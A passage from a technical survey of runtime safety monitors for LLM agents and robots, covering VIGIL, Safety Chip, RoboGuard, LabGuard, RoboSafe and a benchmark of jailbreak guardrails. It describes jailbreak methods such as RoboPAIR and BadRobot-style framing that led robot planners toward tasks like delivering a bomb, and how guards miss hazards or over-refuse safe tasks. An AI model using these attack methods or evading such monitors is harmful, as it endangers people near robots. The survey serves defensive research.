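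VIGIL first converts each tool call into an event with an action, named arguments, a status and a short record of the output. A language model (Claude Opus 4.6) then translates the skill's text into rules, using only actions and values that occur in the run. The rule for the video task is, with shorter names:

```
prec(action = warp     and transform = x,
     action = validate and target = x)
```

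`prec` means that the second event must come before the first. The shared variable `x` ensures that the agent validates the same item it later uses, similar to the matching in Agent-C's `Before` rules. Other forms forbid an event entirely, forbid it until another event has happened, or require a later response.

Finally, the solver Z3 checks the rules against the events. For this rule, the condition on each event $e$ is

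$$\text{warp}(e) \Rightarrow \exists e' \prec e:\; \text{validate}(e') \,\wedge\, e'.\text{target} = e.\text{transform}$$

where $e' \prec e$ means that $e'$ came earlier. The condition fails for the step that uses $M$. Since the events are all known, an ordinary program could evaluate this formula too, as Soteria's monitor does. Z3 also identifies the event that broke the rule, so VIGIL can block that call and report the reason. It can judge a requirement for a later response only at the end of the run.

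Li and colleagues tested VIGIL on 152 recorded runs from two collections of skill tasks, SkillsBench and Skill-Inject:

| Monitor | Violations found (of 72) | False alarms (of 80) |
|---|---|---|
| AgentSpec | 34 | 12 |
| Progent | 40 | 47 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 as a judge of the whole run | 48 | 5 |
| VIGIL | 69 | 8 |

The abstract reports a false alarm rate below 10%, but 8 of 80 is exactly 10%. The selection of runs also helped VIGIL, because the researchers kept a violation only if they could identify it from the recorded events.

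As in Agent-C's tests, AgentSpec could probably have done better, because Li and colleagues encoded its rules without memory of earlier events. On AgentDojo and SafeAgentBench, where a violation can usually be seen in a single call, VIGIL did only slightly better than AgentSpec.

VIGIL depends heavily on identifying what a command acts on. When Li and colleagues removed the step that extracts file names, paths and other values from commands, the share of violations VIGIL caught fell from 96% to 64%.

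Li and colleagues also ran VIGIL on 216 executions of published skills. It raised 44 alerts, 34 of which they confirmed as violations. In one, a skill from the data company Databricks told the agent to stop if its command-line program was outdated, but the agent continued after the version check failed. Another problem came from an NVIDIA skill that set no limit on retries, so an agent kept resubmitting failed jobs to expensive processors. NVIDIA acknowledged the problem. The researchers replaced outside programs with stand-ins that only recorded the calls, so the study tested detection but not live blocking.

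VIGIL took an average of 4.38 seconds per run, including 4.05 seconds for the language model's translation. Li and colleagues suggest saving the translated rules for reuse. This may be difficult because the rules can refer only to what has already happened in a run, and a new tool may require a new translation.

### Wider coverage, less knowledge of the task

A lower-level monitor could catch one of the violations VIGIL missed. A skill required the agent to check an archive after creating it and before deleting the original file. The agent ran a script that created the archive and deleted the original without checking the archive. VIGIL recorded only the call to the script. ActPlane could observe the deletion, and a rule could block it unless a checking program had run since the script wrote the archive.

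But a script might check the archive in its own code, without starting another program. ActPlane would then have no record of the check and would block a legitimate deletion. It also can't verify that a check was adequate, because it doesn't examine file contents.

The same lack of detail affects work on remote services. Some of the harmful actions that ActPlane missed in OpenAgentSafety were uploads and database changes inside a service. The model had written a suitable rule, but these actions produced no event that ActPlane monitors. A rule on the tool call could have named the database and the record, provided the agent made the change through a specific tool, not the shell.

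This suggests using both levels, with the operating system protecting files that no process should touch and tool-level rules covering actions whose meaning depends on the request. In Claude Code, though, users can widen the sandbox's access to files, according to a guide from the University of Vermont, but they can't override a deny rule in settings their organisation manages. Some rules also need information from both levels. One project in ActPlane's study forbids agents to update software packages without approval. The kernel can detect the update, but the approval is in the conversation, so the harness would have to pass it to the kernel. If the model decides what counts as approval, the kernel will enforce that decision even when it is wrong.

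## Temporal logic for robots in Safety Chip and RoboGuard

ActPlane can block a commit until the tests pass because the kernel registers both events. Rules for a household robot concern stoves, rooms and people, but its operating system has no events for these. Robotics researchers therefore write rules about facts such as "the stove is on", which a program has to work out from sensors, a map or a simulator. They often write these rules in linear temporal logic (LTL), which also inspired Agent-C's operators.

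### Household rules as formulas

An LTL formula combines facts with "and", "or", "not" and four main operators about time:

| Operator | Meaning | Household rule | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| $G\,p$ | $p$ holds at every step | Never run the microwave with metal inside | $G\,\neg(\text{microwave on} \wedge \text{metal inside})$ |
| $F\,p$ | $p$ holds now or at some later step | If the stove is on, turn it off eventually | $G(\text{stove on} \to F\,\neg\text{stove on})$ |
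| $X\,p$ | $p$ holds at the next step | If the fridge is open, close it in the next step | $G(\text{fridge open} \to X\,\neg\text{fridge open})$ |
| $p\;U\;q$ | $q$ holds eventually, and $p$ holds until then | Don't pick up the pie before putting the salmon in the fridge | $\neg\text{holding pie}\;\,U\;\,\text{salmon in fridge}$ |

*SENTINEL* (Zhan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses rules like those about the microwave and the stove to test whether robot agents plan and act safely. Its only basic temporal operators are $X$ and $U$, because $F\,p$ can be written as "true until $p$" and $G\,p$ means that "not $p$" never happens.

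The pie rule comes from *Plug in the Safety Chip* (Yang, Raman and colleagues, 2023) and shows how a translation can go wrong. "Until" requires the salmon to reach the fridge at some point, so a robot that makes tea and touches neither the salmon nor the pie breaks the rule. The variant weak until, written $W$, doesn't have this requirement. Yang and colleagues use $U$ for the pie rule but $W$ for "don't go to bedside table before going to bookshelf", although the two English sentences have the same form.

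### The stove automaton

"Never leave the kitchen while the stove is on" becomes

$$G(\text{stove on} \to \text{in kitchen})$$

The version in *ProbGuard* is more lenient, since it forbids only absences longer than a time limit. Neither version makes the robot turn the stove off, so suppose the household adds the stove rule from the table. A program can translate the two formulas into one automaton with three states:

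- **Off:** the stove is off. This state is accepting, which means that the robot may finish here.
- **On:** the stove is on and the robot is in the kitchen.
- **Broken:** the robot has been outside the kitchen with the stove on. The automaton can never leave this state.

After each action, the monitor updates the facts and moves the automaton. Here the robot starts in the hall and plans four actions:

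| Action | Stove on? | In kitchen? | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | no | no | Off |
| Walk to the kitchen | no | yes | Off |
| Switch on the stove | yes | yes | On |
| Put a pan on the stove | yes | yes | On |
| Walk to the living room | yes | no | Broken |

To prevent the violation, the monitor has to predict what each action will do, so that it can work out the last row before the robot moves. It can then reject the walk and let the robot switch off the stove first. The monitor can also reject the robot's declaration that the task is finished while the pan is still cooking, because the automaton is then in the state On, which isn't accepting.

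### Safety Chip and its explanations

Yang and colleagues at Brown University built Safety Chip, an early system for enforcing LTL rules on a robot that a language model controls. A person writes each constraint in English. A language model matches the objects and actions in the constraint to a fixed vocabulary of facts and writes a formula. Someone who knows LTL then checks the formula. The system joins the approved formulas into one conjunction and converts it into an automaton.

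The agent proposes one action at a time, and the monitor rejects any action that would leave the automaton unable to reach an accepting state. Without further information, the agent would probably propose something similar again, so Safety Chip uses a language model to explain the violation from the constraints and the facts that changed, and adds the explanation to the agent's prompt. The monitor has already rejected the action, so a poor explanation may waste time but can't let the action through.

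In one example, a robot must deliver a book to a bookshelf under ten rather arbitrary constraints. It first proposes to walk to the bedside table, and the monitor sends it to the bookshelf instead. Later it tries to pick up the book before turning on the coffee machine. When it declares the task done, the monitor rejects this because a robot that shelves the book must also visit the television and put the mail on the office table. The robot does both and tries to finish again, but it still has to visit a statue because it passed through the hallway.

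The tests used a June 2023 version of GPT-4. On simulated household tasks with one to five constraints, the agent obeyed all of them in 56% of runs when they were only in its prompt. With Safety Chip it did so in 94% of runs, and in 100% after experts corrected the formulas. The corrections also raised the share of tasks it completed from 88% to 98%. On Spot, a four-legged robot, Safety Chip had no violations with up to ten constraints, while the agent with constraints in its prompt never obeyed them all when there were more than five. Yang and colleagues assumed that the robot had no mechanical failures and that the experts had missed no translation errors.

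Newer models still make translation errors. Zhan and colleagues had models translate household safety rules into formulas and used automata to test whether each formula was logically equivalent to the correct one. GPT-5.5's formulas were equivalent 71.4% of the time, Claude Opus 4.7's 76.4%, and the older Claude Sonnet 4's 82.1%. Some of the wrong formulas may have been too strict rather than too weak, but overly strict formulas also make a robot less useful, because they can make it refuse ordinary requests.

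Explanations based on formal checks seem to help. Zhan and colleagues let an agent based on Opus 4.7 revise its actions up to three times. Feedback from the formulas improved the rate of safe runs by 10.8%, compared with 5.2% for feedback from a language-model judge. The judge, also Opus 4.7, had missed or misidentified the problem in nearly 83% of unsafe runs.

### RoboGuard writes formulas for each place

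Safety Chip needs an expert to check formulas about particular objects, which is impractical for a robot that enters unfamiliar buildings. *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) describes RoboGuard, in which a language model writes the formulas while the robot is running and nobody checks them.

RoboGuard also assumes that the user may be hostile. Robey and others had earlier created RoboPAIR, a program that jailbreaks robots by finding prompts that get the language model planning a robot's actions to do things its training should make it refuse. One model writes a prompt, another scores the planner's reply, and a third checks that the reply uses commands the robot has. The first model then tries to improve the prompt. RoboPAIR had got the planners of three robots to carry out tasks such as delivering a bomb or blocking an emergency exit.

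Before using RoboGuard, a designer gives it a list of the robot's commands and some general rules. In the main tests, the rules were to respect privacy, not to harm anyone physically and to stay away from hazardous areas. While the robot operates, its mapping software keeps a graph of regions and objects, whose links show where the robot can travel and which objects it can reach from each region.

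Ravichandran and colleagues use a protected language model, which they call the root of trust. It receives the rules, the commands and the map but not the user's request, so a jailbreak in the request can't affect it. Sapien's policy writer is given the request because, in Sapien's threat model, the attacker controls the data instead.

The protected model considers each rule in turn, explains how it applies in this place and writes formulas about the robot's commands. These are some of its formulas for a building with several people in it:

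```
G(!goto(ground_21))      a person is standing there
G(!inspect(knife_1))     it could be a weapon
G(!inspect(person_1))    this would invade their privacy
G(goto(doorway_1) -> F(!goto(doorway_1)))
                         do not block the doorway
```

In this example, RoboPAIR has got the planner to look for a place to detonate explosives. The planner chooses `ground_21` because two people are there, and its plan begins with `goto(ground_21)`. RoboGuard joins all the formulas with "and", builds an automaton from the result and runs the plan through it. The plan's first action violates a formula, so RoboGuard rejects the plan.

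Ravichandran and colleagues call this stage control synthesis. It is meant to find a plan that satisfies every safety formula and otherwise departs as little as possible from the user's request. They adapted it from a method for handling many conflicting requirements with different priorities, and in their version safety always has priority over the request.

The published algorithm is simpler. It gives the robot the proposed plan unchanged if the plan passes, but if the plan fails, it returns only the safety formula and drops even the harmless parts of the plan. A robot could satisfy all four formulas above by standing still, so if someone asks it to check the door and then visit a forbidden area, it may not check the door either.

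### From 92% to 2.3%

For the simulated tests, Ravichandran and colleagues used maps that a robot had made of a laboratory, an office floor and an outdoor office park, with objects and regions added or removed at random. They wrote ten versions of each of seven harmful requests, such as finding a weapon or colliding with a person, and tried each in all three places. This gave 210 trials per attack. GPT-4o served as both the planner and the protected model. The table shows how often the attacks succeeded:

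| Attack | Without RoboGuard | With RoboGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 1.25% | 0.1% |
| Request presented as part of a superhero film | 82.3% | 0.9% |
| RoboPAIR, with prompts developed on the unguarded planner | 92.3% | 2.3% |
| RoboPAIR, told whether RoboGuard blocks each plan | – | 2.5% |
| The same, and also shown the map | – | 2.9% |
| The same, and shown the formulas instead of the map | – | 3.8% |
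| RoboPAIR, shown everything | – | 5.2% |

The 0.1% for direct requests is puzzling, because a single success in 210 trials would be 0.5%. RoboGuard's main result, a fall from 92% to below 2.5%, applies to attackers who didn't prepare for it. The success rate roughly doubles when the attacker can see everything, but it remains low. This attacker was a single program that used 15 model calls per attack, and a more persistent one might do better.

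The robot completed all the safe tasks with and without RoboGuard. But each setting had only ten safe tasks, and most involved finding or inspecting things, such as counting chairs or looking for a lost computer. None required the robot to approach a person. The formulas above forbid the robot from entering a region because a person is there, so they would also stop it from bringing someone a cup of coffee.

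A designer can change the general rules to suit the job. For a disaster-response robot, Ravichandran and colleagues dropped the rules about privacy and harm and added one against obstructing first responders. The robot could then perform safe tasks such as "Go triage the people in the scene". In further tests with this rule set and another for a construction site, only one RoboPAIR attack succeeded, a success rate of 2.5%.

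The protected model's reasoning strongly affects how many attacks succeed. In the office building, 4.3% of RoboPAIR attacks succeeded against the full system. When the model had to write formulas without first reasoning step by step, the rate rose to 12.8%, and making its output more random raised it to 25.7%. The automaton worked the same way each time, so the formulas must have become worse.

Ravichandran and colleagues also tested RoboGuard with 35 harmful prompts on a Jackal, a small wheeled robot with a camera and a laser scanner. All the RoboPAIR attacks succeeded without RoboGuard, and none succeeded with it. The robot again completed its ten safe tasks.

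### The map, the formulas and the controller

RoboGuard guarantees that any plan it passes satisfies the safety formulas. Whether the robot then behaves safely depends on three other things.

RoboGuard needs an accurate, current map, as Ravichandran and colleagues acknowledge. In a test on the Jackal, a jailbroken planner was directing the robot to find and hit a person, but the map contained no people yet. RoboGuard had no formula to apply, so it let the robot explore. As soon as the mapping software added a person, the protected model wrote a new formula and RoboGuard blocked the collision. If the software had failed to detect the person, the model would not have written that formula. Ravichandran and colleagues also acknowledge that attackers can fool robot perception.

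The formulas also have to express what the designer meant. The doorway formula above is supposed to stop the robot from blocking a doorway, but it only requires that some other command eventually follow `goto(doorway_1)`. Because the formula constrains the robot's commands and not its position, the robot could drive into the doorway, send the user a message with its `answer` command and stay there.

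The controller, which carries out the commands, raises a similar problem. `goto` finds its own route through the map, so a robot on its way to a permitted region might pass through `ground_21`. `inspect` also drives the robot to the object it inspects. In one outdoor example, the formulas forbid going to the pavement where a person is standing but allow inspecting a road sign there. RoboGuard rejected the plan in that example because it began with `goto`, but a plan that began by inspecting the sign might have passed. RoboGuard could avoid both problems by expanding each command into the regions the robot will cross before checking the plan, but Ravichandran and colleagues don't describe doing this.

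Zhan and colleagues' results suggest that execution is a serious weakness. With GPT-5.5, 89.9% of high-level plans were safe, but only 67.3% of runs were safe when the agent had to act in a simulator with more detailed physics. The two tests used different tasks, so execution may not explain the whole drop. Zhan and colleagues attribute part of it to unsafe coordinates from the model and to controllers with no safety checks.

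### When no action has a name

RoboGuard checks commands such as `goto`, but some newer robots use a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and an instruction directly into motion. The model never issues a `pour` command, so AgentSpec's rule about pouring water would never fire. A monitor has to estimate a movement's likely effect instead, for example from the angle of the mug and its distance from the laptop.

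The group behind RoboGuard approached this problem with a system called CORE. Ravichandran, Snyder and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots*, have a model look at camera images and mark safe and unsafe areas, such as the floor around a wet-floor sign. CORE doesn't need a map in advance. Let $h(x)$ be the distance from the robot's position $x$ to the edge of the safe area, counted as negative outside it. CORE then chooses the motion closest to the controller's own choice that satisfies

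$$\frac{dh}{dt} \ge -\alpha(h)$$

where $\alpha$ is an increasing function with $\alpha(0) = 0$. The robot can approach the edge quickly from far away but has to slow down as it gets closer, and at the edge it can't go any further. In tests, CORE prevented unsafe plans nearly five times as often as methods that don't reason about context. Its guarantee is only probabilistic, because the model may not notice a hazard before the robot reaches it. CORE's rules also specify where the robot may go, but not the order in which it must do things.

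Signal temporal logic (STL) can express both. It is similar to LTL but can use measured quantities and time limits, so $F_{[0,60]}\,\text{at charger}$ means that the robot reaches a charger within 60 time steps. STL also gives a number, called robustness, which is positive when the rule holds and negative when it fails. For a rule to stay at least half a metre from the stove, with $d_t$ as the distance in metres at step $t$, the robustness is

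$$\rho = \min_t\,(d_t - 0.5)$$

If the robot comes no closer than 0.7 metres, the robustness is 0.2. If it comes within 0.4 metres, the robustness is −0.1.

Yüksel and Aksaray (2026), in *Specification-Aware Distribution Shaping for Robotics Foundation Models*, use STL to restrict a trained robot model without retraining it. Their method applies to models that assign a probability to each of a fixed set of small movements. For each movement, a program simulates what would happen if the robot made it and then did nothing but try to satisfy the rule. If the robot still couldn't reach the charger in time, the movement gets a probability of zero. In effect, the new probabilities are

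$$\pi^*(a) \propto \pi(a)\,J(a)$$

where $\pi(a)$ is the model's own probability for movement $a$, and $J(a)$ is 1 if the simulation satisfies the rule and 0 otherwise. An earlier method, SafeDec, looked only one step ahead. That is enough to keep a robot out of a forbidden area, but not to notice that the charger will soon be out of reach. Yüksel and Aksaray can guarantee that the robot obeys the rule only if it moves exactly as the simulation predicts and the floor plan is known.

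*STeP* (Torshizi, Singh and colleagues, 2026) turns instructions into STL, monitors the rules as the robot moves and uses violations as feedback for a new plan. The system completed 80% of 49 simulated tasks without breaking a constraint. *Logic-VLA* (2026) instead trains the robot's model to read STL formulas. The model can then take a new formula without further training, but whether the robot obeys it depends on the model itself.

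### Choosing between possible movements

Robustness is much less useful for facts that are either true or false. If a robot has to turn on a light, every run in which the light stays off gets the same score, whether the arm moved towards the switch or away from it. In *Composing Learned Robot Behaviors with Temporal Logic at Runtime*, Zoellner, Manganaris and colleagues (2026) address this problem by learning which movements tend to lead to which results.

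Two neural networks are trained on the same demonstrations. One proposes short movements. The other predicts which facts will be true after the next change in the facts that follows a proposed movement, even if that change comes well after the movement ends. Neither network is trained on formulas, so a user can supply a new formula when the robot is already in use.

A program turns the user's formula into an automaton. Each state $q$ has a value $v(q) = \gamma^{d(q)}$, where $d(q)$ is the number of moves to the nearest accepting state and $\gamma$ is between 0 and 1. States from which the robot can no longer satisfy the formula have a value of 0. The score of a movement $A$ is the average value of the states it may lead to:

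$$U(A) = \sum_{q'} P(q' \mid A)\,v(q')$$

Suppose the robot must turn on the light without opening the drawer first, and $\gamma$ is 0.9 (the example is not one of Zoellner and colleagues' own). The formula is $\neg\text{drawer open}\;U\;\text{light on}$. The starting state has a value of 0.9, success has a value of 1 and opening the drawer too early has a value of 0. The network predicts these probabilities for two movements:

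| Movement | Light on | Drawer open | Success | No change of state | Violation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Towards the switch | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.19 | 0.01 | 0.97 |
| Towards the drawer | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.19 | 0.76 | 0.22 |

The robot moves towards the switch. After each movement, the program updates the automaton with the facts it observes, and the network proposes new movements.

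This method steers the robot but can't stop it from moving, so the robot always makes the highest-scoring movement, even if every candidate leads towards the drawer. Zoellner and colleagues say they can't guarantee that the robot satisfies the formula, partly because the program looks ahead only to the next change in the facts. The program also treats the predicted facts as independent, which can distort the scores when facts tend to occur together.

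Users can also add constraints that weren't among the facts in training, such as an area to avoid, as long as they have a useful robustness score. A third network predicts the path that the chosen movement would produce. The program then adjusts the movement $A$ in small steps of size $\alpha$ in the direction that increases the robustness $\rho$:

$$A \leftarrow A + \alpha\,\nabla_A\,\rho$$

Zoellner and colleagues tested this on a simulated robot arm, with 50 runs for each constraint. The table shows how often the arm completed the task and obeyed the constraint:

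| Task and constraint | Without adjustment | With adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Turn off a switch and avoid an area | 42% | 98% |
| Move a door and keep the hand at a set angle | 0% | 82% |
| Close a drawer and keep the gripper open | 0% | 98% |

The average rose from 14% to 92.7% on constraints the robot had never been trained on. The robot still failed about one run in fourteen, which is too many if the area to avoid contains a person.

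The method was also good at combining familiar behaviours in new ways. In the same simulator, the arm learned from six hours of human play and then followed six complex instructions with an average success rate of 94.3%. In a simpler navigation test, it completed all runs of three long instructions after training only on single-goal demonstrations. DOPPLER, an earlier method, completed between 12% and 60%.

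Zoellner and colleagues used a real robot arm to collect 130 demonstrations of picking up a box of crackers and pouring from it into one or both of two bowls. Given a new instruction to keep alternating between the bowls, the arm completed three full cycles in all five trials. Another new instruction was to hold the box upright until it was near a bowl, a rule that would also suit a robot carrying a mug of water past a laptop.

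The method depends on a fixed list of facts and a program that can recognise them. In the simulator, the program could read the positions of the switch and drawer directly, but on the real arm it used tracking software to estimate the position of the box. To follow the kitchen rule in a real home, the robot would need a reliable way to tell whether the stove is on.

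## Laboratory rules and a shared test of robot guards

A robot in a chemistry laboratory faces a harder version of the stove problem. Whether it may pour one beaker into another depends on what both contain, and many liquids look alike. But laboratories have written safety rules, and *LabGuard* (Yang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) turns such rules into monitors for a robot. *LabGuard* comes from a different group than Safety Chip.

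### From a written rule to a blocked pour

One of their examples is "Do not mix with sodium hypochlorite during operations." Sodium hypochlorite is the active ingredient of bleach. The rule concerns hydrochloric acid, which releases toxic chlorine gas when it meets bleach. A language model converts the sentence into six fields:

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Type of constraint | Chemical incompatibility |
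| Substances | Hydrochloric acid, sodium hypochlorite |
| Actions it applies to | Pour, transfer, mix |
| Condition | The destination must not already contain an incompatible substance |
| Severity | High |
| Response | Block |

An ordinary program then compiles the fields into a monitor. It uses the constraint type to choose a ready-made check from a library, here `MaterialCompatibilityCheck`, so the language model never writes the checking code. If no check fits, the compiler rejects the rule. The compiler also looks up each substance in a registry that lists which other substances it must not touch.

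Let $I(a)$ be the registry's list of substances incompatible with $a$. Two substances may mix if

$$b \notin I(a) \;\wedge\; a \notin I(b)$$

During the run, LabGuard keeps a record of every container's substance, volume, temperature and capacity, and of the robot's position and movement. Suppose beaker A contains the acid, beaker B contains bleach, and the controller proposes to pour A into B. The rule applies to pouring, so the monitor reads the record for both beakers, finds the two substances incompatible and blocks the action.

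If B contained water, the monitor would allow the pour and update the record to show acid in B. It would block a later attempt to add bleach to B. The rule is therefore stateful, although earlier actions don't appear in its text.

The monitor depends on this record being accurate. Software can supply the contents of every beaker in a simulator, but in a real laboratory someone would probably have to register each bottle, and a wrong label would defeat even a correctly translated rule. Jingpu Yang and colleagues ran all their tests in simulation and acknowledge that a physical robot would also have to handle sensor noise and calibration errors.

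Besides its written rules, LabGuard has checks that keep the robot's hand inside its workspace and its joints away from their limits, and that cap each joint's speed at 80% of the maximum. These checks can modify a movement instead of blocking it.

### The hazards LabGuard misses

Jingpu Yang and colleagues collected 203 rules from laboratory manuals, chemical hazard statements, reference works and experts, then paraphrased them to get 812 training examples. They fine-tuned a small language model, Qwen3-8B, and added text patterns to help it recognise substances. For the main test, they left one type of source out of the training data at a time and tested the model on that type.

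The model identified which actions a rule applies to with an F1 score of 79.4 (F1 combines precision and recall, and 100 is perfect). It reproduced the exact condition for only 23.1% of the rules, but this matters less because the library's check supplies much of the condition once LabGuard has determined when to apply it.

According to its abstract, LabGuard reduced unsafe events from 39.5% to 23.8%. The 39.5% baseline comes from monitors built with the same language model before fine-tuning, not from an unguarded robot. The guard also logged the unsafe events itself, so both figures may leave out hazards it didn't detect.

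A separate test replayed 100 scripted scenarios, with these results:

| Source of the monitors' fields | Unsafe scenarios caught (of 70) | False alarms (of 30) |
|---|---|---|
| Text patterns alone | 34 | 9 |
| Fine-tuned model | 41 | 7 |
| Correct fields, labelled by people | 54 | 4 |

Even with perfect translation, LabGuard missed 16 unsafe scenarios because its library had no suitable check for hazards such as reactions that give off heat. It also raised false alarms in 4 of the 30 safe scenarios, which the language model can't have caused.

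The researchers then attached LabGuard to a learned controller in LabUtopia, a laboratory simulator. LabGuard changed fewer than 0.5% of the controller's steps, and the success rate rose slightly or moderately on all 14 tasks. The largest gain was on heating a liquid, from 33% to 47%, but results varied by about 10 points between repetitions.

In a further test designed to provoke unsafe pouring, violations counted by an independent check fell from 2.8 to 0.6 per attempt, and the robot completed 40% of attempts instead of 10%. The filter on joint positions and speeds alone reduced violations to 0.9, so most of the reduction didn't require a written chemical rule.

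### RoboSafe writes checks during the task

LabGuard's rules are fixed before the robot starts. *RoboSafe* (2025) describes a guard that uses a vision-language model, which takes both images and text, to write new checks as the robot works.

Before each action, the model lists the objects in view and their relevant properties, such as whether they are sharp. It retrieves the three most relevant earlier cases from memory, then writes short tests in Python. Before the robot switches on a microwave, for example, a test could check for metal inside. If any test detects a danger, the guard blocks the action. The guard adds tests that ran without errors to its memory.

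RoboSafe also checks the order of actions. At the start of the task, the model infers three kinds of requirement from the instruction. One action may have to come before another, such as taking a fork out of the microwave before switching it on. An action may also have to follow another immediately, or within a set number of steps, as with turning off the stove. If the robot breaks one of these requirements, the guard inserts the missing action, then returns the robot to its plan.

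The RoboSafe paper reports tests of the guard on SafeAgentBench with three agents based on GPT-4o. The agents carried out 84.1% of the hazardous tasks without a guard and 4.8% with RoboSafe. They completed 96.2% of the safe tasks without it and 89.0% with it. On longer tasks that require a safe order of actions, RoboSafe raised completion from 8% to 32%. It also stopped a small physical robot arm in two demonstrations, one with a knife and one with a falling wooden cube.

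### Six guards on the same household tasks

An independent test produced very different results for RoboSafe. In October 2026, *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared six guards on one robot agent. The lead researcher, Xunguang Wang, is not the Wang who led AgentSpec.

The test used 300 unsafe and 300 safe tasks from SafeAgentBench in AI2-THOR, a household simulator. Either GPT-4o or DeepSeek-V3.2, an open-weight model, planned the robot's actions from a list of 17 skills. Five attacks altered the unsafe instructions to get them past the planner and the guard. Three came from the BadRobot collection. One set the request in a fictional context, one added an instruction to output the actions even if the robot refused in words, and one rewrote the request in innocent language. The fourth, POEX, added a short string of text optimised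 on a different model. The fifth, RoboPAIR, revised its prompt over ten rounds.

The main measure is the hazard rate, the share of unsafe runs in which the harm happens in the simulator. Xunguang Wang and colleagues compared the final state of the objects with a prepared description if one existed and otherwise had GPT-4o judge the robot's actions. They also measured the bypass rate, the share of unsafe runs in which the guard never intervenes.

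Three of the guards are new here. MADRA has several language models debate whether an instruction is dangerous. Llama Guard 3 Vision and EMBGuard are models fine-tuned to classify requests or plans as safe or unsafe. The table shows the versions of these two that read only the text of the instruction:

| Guard | Hazard rate, GPT-4o | Hazard rate, DeepSeek | Safe tasks blocked, DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|
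| None | 47.7% | 41.9% | – |
| AgentSpec | 35.6% | 31.6% | 3.7% |
| RoboGuard | 23.9% | 23.7% | 3.3% |
| MADRA | 13.4% | 24.6% | 5.7% |
| Llama Guard | 20.1% | 17.7% | 2.7% |
| EMBGuard | 19.7% | 17.5% | 18.1% |
| RoboSafe | 5.8% | 15.1% | 74.9% |

RoboSafe prevented the most harm, but mainly because it blocked almost everything. With GPT-4o, it intervened in 93% of the unsafe runs and 91% of the safe ones. The robot completed 11.3% of the safe tasks, compared with 64.8% without a guard and 63.8% with AgentSpec. The 11.3% is far below the 89% in RoboSafe's own test. The two tests used different agents, and the implementations may also have differed, but Xunguang Wang and colleagues don't investigate the gap.

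With DeepSeek, the robot completed 61.9% of the safe tasks without a guard, 59.2% with Llama Guard and 20.7% with RoboSafe. Llama Guard seems the best compromise in this test, though it still let through more than a third of the hazards.

With GPT-4o, RoboGuard intervened in only 18% of the unsafe runs, yet the hazard rate fell by 24 points, more than those interventions could have prevented. Xunguang Wang and colleagues attribute the drop to RoboGuard's ability to request a new plan. That could explain the mismatch if they counted a run as a bypass whenever RoboGuard rejected one plan and accepted the next. RoboGuard also did much worse than in its original tests, where at most 5.2% of RoboPAIR attacks succeeded. Those tests were mostly about where a robot went and what it inspected, whereas many of the hazards in this test come from handling liquids and appliances.

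Showing the classifiers the robot's camera image made them worse at stopping attacks. The bypass rate rose from 40% to 54% for Llama Guard and from 33% to 64% for EMBGuard, although both also blocked fewer safe tasks. The researchers suggest that an image full of ordinary household objects makes a dangerous instruction look safer.

### AgentSpec's 0% and 36%

In AgentSpec's original test on SafeAgentBench, the robot carried out none of the hazardous tasks, but in the October test it carried out 36%. RoboSafe had also tested AgentSpec with three agents, which carried out between 61% and 74% of the hazardous tasks.

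A difference in measures can't explain much of this, because all three tests count hazardous tasks that the robot carried out. The wording of the tasks doesn't seem to matter much either. AgentSpec's bypass rate stayed between 79% and 83% across all five attacks, while Llama Guard's ranged from 15% to 67%. In RoboSafe's tests, a jailbreak raised AgentSpec's average hazard rate only from 66.2% to 66.9%. This would be expected, since AgentSpec's rules check the robot's actions and not the user's request.

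The most likely explanation is that the later groups' rules covered fewer hazards. For the original test, AgentSpec's developers wrote rules for the benchmark's known hazards. The later groups don't print their rules, but in the October test no rule fired in four out of five unsafe runs. Their rules also lowered the robot's completion of safe tasks by only 1 point, compared with 4 points in the original test, which suggests that they were narrower.

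The 0% result therefore shows that AgentSpec can express rules for these hazards. The later results are probably a better guide to what happens when the rules have gaps, as they would in a home whose hazards nobody has listed.

### Why some rule-based guards are slow

Xunguang Wang and colleagues also measured how much time each guard's own checks took per safe task, with GPT-4o as the planner:

| Guard | Time per safe task |
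|---|---|
| AgentSpec | 0.00 s |
| Llama Guard and EMBGuard, all versions | 0.12–0.60 s |
| RoboGuard | 7.59 s |
| MADRA | 9.72 s |
| RoboSafe | 22.81 s |

AgentSpec, RoboGuard and RoboSafe are all classed as rule-based, but only AgentSpec works without a language model. It compares text and object states, which takes practically no time. RoboGuard needs a model to write formulas for each scene, and RoboSafe needs one before every action. The fine-tuned classifiers also use a model, but each check takes a single call.

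RoboGuard's formulas don't depend on the user's request, so a robot that stays in one building could presumably reuse them until its map changes. RoboSafe can reuse less because its tests depend on the current action and scene. LabGuard does its translation before the run and uses no language model while the robot moves, so the amount of computation its checks need should be closer to AgentSpec's.

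RoboSafe reports 0.15 seconds for checking and executing, compared with 0.13 seconds without a guard. The 0.15 seconds probably excludes the time the model takes to write the tests.

A check that runs quickly can still intervene late. AgentSpec stopped runs after 51% to 115% of the time the whole task took without a guard. Llama Guard, which read the instruction before planning began, stopped runs after 2% to 6% of that time. By the time AgentSpec intervenes, the robot has usually finished planning and carried out some of the plan.

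### When the robot departs from the plan

All six guards in the October test decide before an action starts. But a robot may need a minute to fetch a cup, and if a person walks in front of it during that time, a plan that was safe when the guard approved it becomes dangerous to continue. The robot's grip may also slip, or its arm may push harder than intended. LabGuard checks each small movement, which helps with speed and position, but it has no general procedure for recovering from a failure.

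*Harnessing Embodied Agents* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a monitor that keeps running while the robot acts. Each robot skill comes with a description of the conditions it needs, its risk and how to undo it. To undo a grasp, the robot releases the object and pulls back its arm.

Suppose a robot has to fetch an object from a workspace it shares with people. The monitor first checks each skill against the rules for that workspace. It approves the grasp but lowers the permitted force and speed. Once the robot starts, a component called the watcher tracks its progress, force, speed and other signals. If a person comes too close, the watcher pauses the robot and calls for a human supervisor. The robot resumes when the space is clear.

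If the grip becomes unstable, another component selects how to recover. It can retry a limited number of times, run a recovery skill, return the robot to an earlier safe state or ask a person to take over. The choice depends on the setting. A simulated robot may try again after a failed grasp, while a real one holding something fragile may have to pause and wait for a person.

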